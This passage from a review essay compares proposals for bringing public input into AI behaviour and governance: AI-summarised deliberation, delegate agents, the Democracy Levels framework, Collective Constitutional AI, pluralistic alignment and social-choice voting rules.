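The essay's case for AI depends partly on AI reaching more people than an assembly can, but the evidence came from small groups. The Habermas Machine's trials used groups of about five. The trial of Generative Social Choice covered 100 people but never gave the model more than 20 people's opinions at once, because the model could process only a limited amount of text. Revel and Pénigaud did not know whether the summaries would be as good with thousands of contributions.

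They also worry about bias. Studies had found that language models lean to the political left when answering questions and make people's writing more alike, but it was unclear whether these faults would also affect summaries. They suggest testing this by giving a model sets of opinions with a known imbalance and checking whether it exaggerates the majority. Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026), in *Position*, are more confident that models can summarise thousands of contributions, but they too report that minority views often go missing. They similarly conclude that language models should stay "at arm's length" from formal decisions.

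Overreliance is harder to fix, because the model that prompts people to reflect may also steer their thinking. Revel and Pénigaud propose laboratory studies with professional facilitators, who know how to spot pressure in a conversation. They also suggest that a model's known errors might help by keeping users alert.

Some systems built in 2026 try to solve the problem of scale by having AI agents deliberate in people's place. *HABERMOLT* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) describes a public platform where an AI agent interviews its user, stores notes on their views and then joins deliberations by itself. The agent writes an opinion for the user, ranks proposed group statements and may propose one. The platform had 159 agents and 2,404 opinions across 140 deliberations. Individual discussions were still small, with an average of about 17 opinions each.

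The agents' opinions were also too similar. On a scale where 1 means identical, the average similarity within a deliberation was 0.745 when agents wrote from their notes, but 0.649 when they first interviewed the user on the topic. The size of this gap is uncertain because only 33 opinions came from topic interviews. In one deliberation, 36 of 54 opinions began with the same four words. Users could correct their agents at any time, but only 8 of 91 had ever revised an opinion. Most activity on the platform therefore fails the reflective criterion, and Low and colleagues leave open whether it changes anyone's mind.

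Their experiments also bear on whether an AI Reflector could do without the will matrix. They compared the platform's method, in which agents rank statements, with summaries that a model wrote in one go. Two language models judged which statement represented each agent better. The ranked winner beat a plain summary in 62 per cent of one judge's clear verdicts and 93 per cent of the other's. But when the summarising model was told to be specific, its summary beat the plain one in 26 per cent of the first judge's verdicts and 87 per cent of the second's. Rankings probably help, but it is unclear by how much, because the experiment covered only ten deliberations, the judges disagreed widely and no users gave ratings.

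In *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026) asked 746 Americans to divide a budget among AI safety priorities in three ways: by talking with four AI agents themselves, by sending an agent to talk for them, and by giving their views to a single AI system. Average satisfaction was 7.6 out of 10 for taking part directly, 6.9 for sending an agent and 6.1 for the single system. One participant felt that their agent "was steamrolled". People changed their own allocations by 15.4 percentage points when they took part directly and by 13.9 when they sent an agent.

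In separate simulations with nearly 6,000 deliberations, an agent had more influence on the result if it was instructed to write longer messages or to cooperate less. Agents running on Claude also had more influence than agents running on other models. This is direct evidence for Revel and Pénigaud's worry about equal control, because a person's influence depended on how they instructed the agent and which company's model it used. Anthis and colleagues recommend using such agents to amplify human participation, not to replace it. DemocracyNext's *Deliberative Muscles & AI* makes a similar distinction. It lists the AI Reflector among the uses that support self-reflection, and agents that represent people in simulated deliberations among the uses that compete with it.

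## How her views compare with collective constitutions and pluralistic alignment

Revel and Pénigaud give AI summaries a purely advisory role. Revel also co-wrote, with 13 others, a framework called the Democracy Levels, which encourages AI companies to hand some binding decisions to the public. *Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2024) sets out the framework. The group first presented it at a workshop in 2024, and the full paper appeared at ICML 2025, a major machine learning conference.

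### The Democracy Levels

The levels describe how much decision-making power a company or regulator has given to a democratic process. A process counts as democratic here if the participants are in some way equal at an essential stage of the decision. The running example is a set of rules on how AI systems may be used to persuade people.

| Level | What the democratic process does | Rules on AI persuasion |
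|---|---|---|
| L0 | Nothing | The company writes the rules |
| L1 | Informs the company, when the company asks and on a question it sets | Participants make recommendations, which the company interprets |
| L2 | Produces a complete decision that takes effect by default | The company adopts the participants' rules unless it amends or vetoes them under a procedure set in advance |
| L3 | Makes a binding decision | The company must adopt the rules if they are feasible |
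| L4 | Makes binding decisions and starts automatically under a set condition | The process starts, for example, whenever the company is about to deploy a new model |
| L5 | Also decides when and how to use such processes, with checks and balances | Democratic bodies control when and how the rules come up for review |

Revel and her co-authors place Anthropic's Collective Constitutional AI, in which members of the public proposed principles for a chatbot, at L1. It would have reached L2 if Anthropic had decided in advance how it would edit, accept and reject the principles, and L3 if it had promised to adopt them. The participants' work could have been the same at all three levels. Meta's Community Forums, which gather representative groups to discuss AI, are also at L1 because their conclusions only inform Meta's policies and products.

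A process can reach a high level and still be poor. Meta's Oversight Board regularly makes binding decisions about individual posts, which puts that part of its work at L4, but Meta did not design the board to be representative. Ovadya and colleagues therefore assess quality separately, by looking at whether participants are representative and well informed, whether outsiders can check the process, whether the company can legally bind itself, and whether the public accepts the result. They warn that moving a weak process up the levels could bind a company to a bad decision.

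### Binding decisions by people and by models

In their 2025 essay, Revel and Pénigaud write that making AI-generated collective judgements binding would be "profoundly disempowering", whereas L3 and above make the public's decisions binding. The two positions are compatible if people reach the decision themselves. For example, a company could pick 100 citizens by lot to decide how its chatbot should answer questions about care for elderly parents. They would hear from carers and doctors, argue, and vote on a rule. Everyone could see how the votes count, and the members could defend the rule in public. If the company instead collected 100,000 short essays and adopted a rule that a language model derived from them, Revel and Pénigaud's objections about opacity, accountability and blind deference would all apply.

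According to the essay, the organisers of citizens' assemblies choose the experts, the priorities and often the question. The higher levels help with this problem. At L4 the company can no longer avoid a subject by never calling an assembly, and at L5 it also loses control over how the process works.

The distinction is less clear when a model does part of the work. Ovadya and colleagues welcome AI tools in democratic processes, and one of their worked examples is a partial assessment of the Habermas Machine, which drafts a group statement from people's opinions. They find that outsiders cannot easily audit how it weighs those opinions, and that participants could distort the result by misrepresenting their views. These are reasons not to give it binding power, but they come from the assessment of quality, and the definitions of the levels don't exclude a binding AI summary. The essay is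 stricter. Revel co-wrote both, so the simplest reading is that she supports binding decisions by citizens and opposes them by models, although neither paper uses those words.

### A constitution written by the public

Constitutional AI, Anthropic's training method, replaces some of the human comparisons in RLHF with comparisons made by a model. The model reads two answers alongside principles from a written constitution and picks the better one, and these choices train the reward model. Normally the company writes the principles, but for *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024), Huang, Liao and colleagues collected them from 1,002 American adults.

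The sample matched the adult population by age, gender, income and geography. It excluded people who had never read about or discussed generative AI, because such participants had produced poor data in a pilot. Participants used Polis, where they had to vote on at least 30 statements before adding their own. They submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The researchers kept 275 statements after removing duplicates, nonsense, offensive statements and requests that a constitution could not fulfil, such as asking the AI to report illegal activity.

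Polis's software sorted the participants into two groups by how they voted. The researchers then scored each statement s by multiplying its estimated approval in the groups:

GAC(s) = Π over groups g of P(agree | g, s)

The researchers took the statements with the highest group-aware consensus (GAC) scores until they had 95 distinct ideas, the same number as in Anthropic's own constitution, which made the cut-off 0.723. A statement with 90 per cent approval in one group and 80 per cent in the other scores 0.72 and narrowly fails, while one with 86 per cent in both scores 0.74 and passes. Every successful statement needed at least 72.3 per cent approval in each group, so the test was much harder to pass than a simple majority, although *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) describes the process as a kind of majority rule.

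About half the ideas in the public constitution overlapped with Anthropic's. The public one emphasized objectivity and accessibility for people with disabilities more, and it more often described what the AI should do than what it should avoid. The researchers trained one model on each constitution and kept everything else the same. The two models scored almost equally on language and mathematics, and human raters found them about equally helpful. The public model showed less social bias in all nine categories tested, including disability. When someone asked whether the moon landing was faked, the public model explained the evidence that it was real, while the other declined to answer.

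These differences fit the two constitutions, but Huang and colleagues had no direct measure of how closely either model followed its principles. They also compared single training runs, so some of the smaller differences may be due to chance.

Revel and colleagues list the multiplication rule used to select statements as a form of bridging, and it can leave people out in the same way. Suppose 30 per cent of participants in each of two groups want a chatbot to respect religious duties towards parents, and the others have no opinion. The statement scores 0.09 (0.3 × 0.3) and is dropped, although nobody objects to it.

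Justified representation would probably not bring it back. With 1,002 people and 95 ideas, the rule requires that among any 11 people who agree on a statement, at least one approves of something on the list. Almost everyone will approve of at least one of 95 popular principles, such as being respectful, so the list almost certainly meets this requirement already. The researchers would need a stricter guarantee, under which a group of 300 people gets many principles that it supports.

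Broad approval is easier to defend as a test for shared rules than as a test for comments. Readers can ignore a comment they dislike, but a constitution applies to every user. Huang and colleagues also left the model to resolve conflicts between principles, and adding principles that one camp wants and another rejects would create more such conflicts. The better remedy for the missing religious principle may be to let users bring their own values to a conversation.

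The process also involved little reflection, because participants voted on one another's statements without discussing them. Huang and colleagues suggest that deliberation might produce a more considered result. They add that people who agree on a principle may disagree about how to apply it. For example, nearly everyone can support "unbiased" advice and still disagree about what an unbiased chatbot should tell the woman whose father can no longer live alone.

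### Three ways for a model to be pluralistic

In *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024) focus more on how a model can serve people who continue to disagree than on common rules. They define three kinds of pluralism, which would lead to different answers about the father.

An Overton pluralistic model presents all the reasonable answers. The name comes from the Overton window, the range of opinions that a society considers acceptable. An answer counts as reasonable if suggestive but inconclusive evidence supports it, or if large parts of the population agree with it. The model would explain the case for taking the father in and the case for a care home. Setting the limits of the window is the hard part, because presenting a fringe view as one of two equal sides creates a false balance.

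A steerable model answers faithfully from a chosen perspective, such as a religion or a school of political thought. The woman could ask it for advice that puts family duty first. Developers must decide which perspectives to allow, and a model told to answer as a member of some group may produce a stereotype.

A distributionally pluralistic model gives each answer as often as a chosen population would, like the random rule in the care-home case. This is useful for simulating a survey but odd for giving advice, because the recommendation depends on chance. Harmful opinions would also appear in proportion to their popularity.

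Sorensen and colleagues found that alignment training tended to reduce distributional pluralism. They measured the distance between the distribution of a model's answers to survey questions and that of Americans' answers, with zero meaning that the two were the same. The distance rose from 0.36 to 0.52 for Google's Gemma and from 0.37 to 0.53 for the larger of two Llama 2 models from Meta. These models are now old, so the figures are weak evidence about current ones. Researchers have also begun training models for the other kinds of pluralism. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a way to teach one small model to give several perspectives. An earlier method needed a set of community-specific models and another model to merge their answers.

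Sorensen and colleagues deliberately leave open whom a model should be aligned to. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* makes this a separate part of the definition, arguing that a claim of pluralism is incomplete unless it specifies whose preferences define success. Revel's work is mostly about this question. An Overton answer and an AI Reflector's summary may look alike, since both describe where people differ, but a model can write an Overton answer without consulting anyone.

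Her work on representation could also help decide what goes into an Overton answer. Suppose 100 people mark the answers they approve of, and the chatbot has room for four. Justified representation would ensure that, among any 25 people who approve of the same answer, at least one approves of an answer the chatbot includes. This would stop a developer from filling all four places with versions of the majority's view, though it would not settle which answers are reasonable.

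### Social choice and reflection

In *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) suggest a similar approach, in which a voting rule picks several answers and the chatbot lists them as bullet points. They argue more generally that developers should use social choice theory to decide whom to ask, what form of feedback to collect and which voting rule to apply.

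They give the example of near-identical options, which they call clones. Some standard versions of RLHF implicitly use the Borda count, and clones can change its winner. Suppose 60 annotators prefer answer A, taking the father in, and 40 prefer answer B, the care home, so A wins. The developer then adds a clumsier wording of B, which everyone ranks just below B. With two points for each first place and one for each second, A gets 60 × 2 = 120 points and B gets 60 × 1 + 40 × 2 = 140, so B wins even though no annotator has changed their mind about A and B. Language models often produce near-duplicates, so a rule that clones cannot affect is clearly useful in practice.

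Conitzer and colleagues sketch several remedies. A developer could have multiple people rank the same answers, then merge their rankings with an explicit voting rule before training the reward model. Or a model could predict how different kinds of people would rate an answer and simulate a vote among a representative population. The developer could use the results in training, or run such a vote every time a user asks a question.

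Conitzer and colleagues mainly look for better ways to collect and combine people's judgements, and Revel's ranking study is similar in spirit. In their essay, however, Revel and Pénigaud want people to reconsider their judgements before they vote.

Conitzer and colleagues recognise that people's answers can be inconsistent or depend on how a question is asked, but they are wary of correcting for this. They question whether the "true" values behind people's answers exist, and worry that someone could use corrections to remove inconvenient feedback. Revel and Pénigaud have similar doubts about a true collective will. Reflection partly addresses the concerns about correction because people revise their own answers, though the model's prompts may still steer them.

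The simulated vote is the proposal furthest from Revel's view because the people it represents never see the question and the result goes straight to the user. But Conitzer and colleagues have the stronger argument on transparency. Anyone can inspect a published voting rule, even if they can't inspect the predicted ratings that go into it, while an AI Reflector may have no explicit rule.

| Proposal | Who is asked | What is collected | How it is combined | Force of the result |
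|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | 1,002 American adults | Principles and votes | Approval across two groups | Trained a research model |
| Sorensen and colleagues | Left open | Depends on the kind of pluralism | All reasonable answers, one chosen perspective, or a matching distribution | Shapes the model's answers |
| Conitzer and colleagues | Stakeholders or their representatives | Rankings, ratings or comments | An explicit voting rule | Trains the model or picks its answer |
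| Revel and Pénigaud | Potentially anyone | Free text after reflection | A model's summary | Informs people who decide |
| Ovadya and colleagues | Usually a representative group chosen by lot | Recommendations or complete rules | Deliberation and decision by the group | Advisory at L1, binding from L3 |

### What companies have done with public input

Public input appears to have had only a small effect on commercial chatbots. Ovadya and colleagues, citing Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, report that Anthropic used one clause from the public constitution to train a deployed model. Anthropic has since revised its constitution. According to *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026), the new version is meant to give more guidance on what the model should do when values conflict than the original, which offered little. The same paper concludes that current alignment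 methods, with few exceptions, do not allow meaningful public participation. It cites work by Huang and colleagues and 2025 work by Eloundou and colleagues as exceptions.

OpenAI's Democratic Inputs to AI programme funded experiments in collective decisions about how models should behave. But *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, a June 2026 survey, finds that major AI companies have explored democratic alignment but do not seem to have meaningfully adopted it. Outside assessments like this one may miss internal uses of public input. Still, the known examples are closer to L1 than to L2, because the companies chose when to seek public input and how to use it.

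### Is collective input democratic?

Critics argue that such exercises lack democratic legitimacy even when they are well run. *Corporations Constitute Intelligence* (2026) accepts that Anthropic's experiment proved the public can help write an AI constitution, but objects that a company's constitution, however thoughtful, remains the company's judgement, and that the authority to govern AI belongs with public institutions. *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* (2025) warns that a collective approach may be "democratic in name only", depending on the procedure that turns people's input into rules. In Collective Constitutional AI, the researchers moderated the statements, chose the cut-off and reworded the principles. They tried to limit their own influence and explicitly avoided claiming that the result was the will of the American public.

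The criticism also covers what the public gets to decide. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) argues for collective input into the infrastructure, objectives and design of AI systems, since supplying data gives people little control over them. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (2025) argues that democratic consent must be revocable, so people need a way to raise problems collectively after a system's release. A constitution based on one survey in 2023 provides neither this kind of input nor a way to raise later problems.

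Ovadya and colleagues give the best reply. They agree that government action is crucial, but point out that companies can act faster, know more about their systems and operate across borders. They also note that governments may be undemocratic. Companies could test new democratic processes that governments later adopt. The levels also make exaggeration easier to spot, because a company at L1 cannot honestly claim that the public decides.

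This is a good case for experiments, but it doesn't show that a company's promise to obey the public is enough. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* notes that AI companies' "prosocial" governance arrangements have proved vulnerable to pressure for profit from those who control resources such as computing power. A binding process would be more credible if a court could enforce it, so the framework's test of whether a company can legally bind itself is very important. Revel and Pénigaud's essay is closer to the critics on this point, because it leaves binding decisions to parliaments and courts. But no parliament represents all of a chatbot's users, who may live in a hundred countries.
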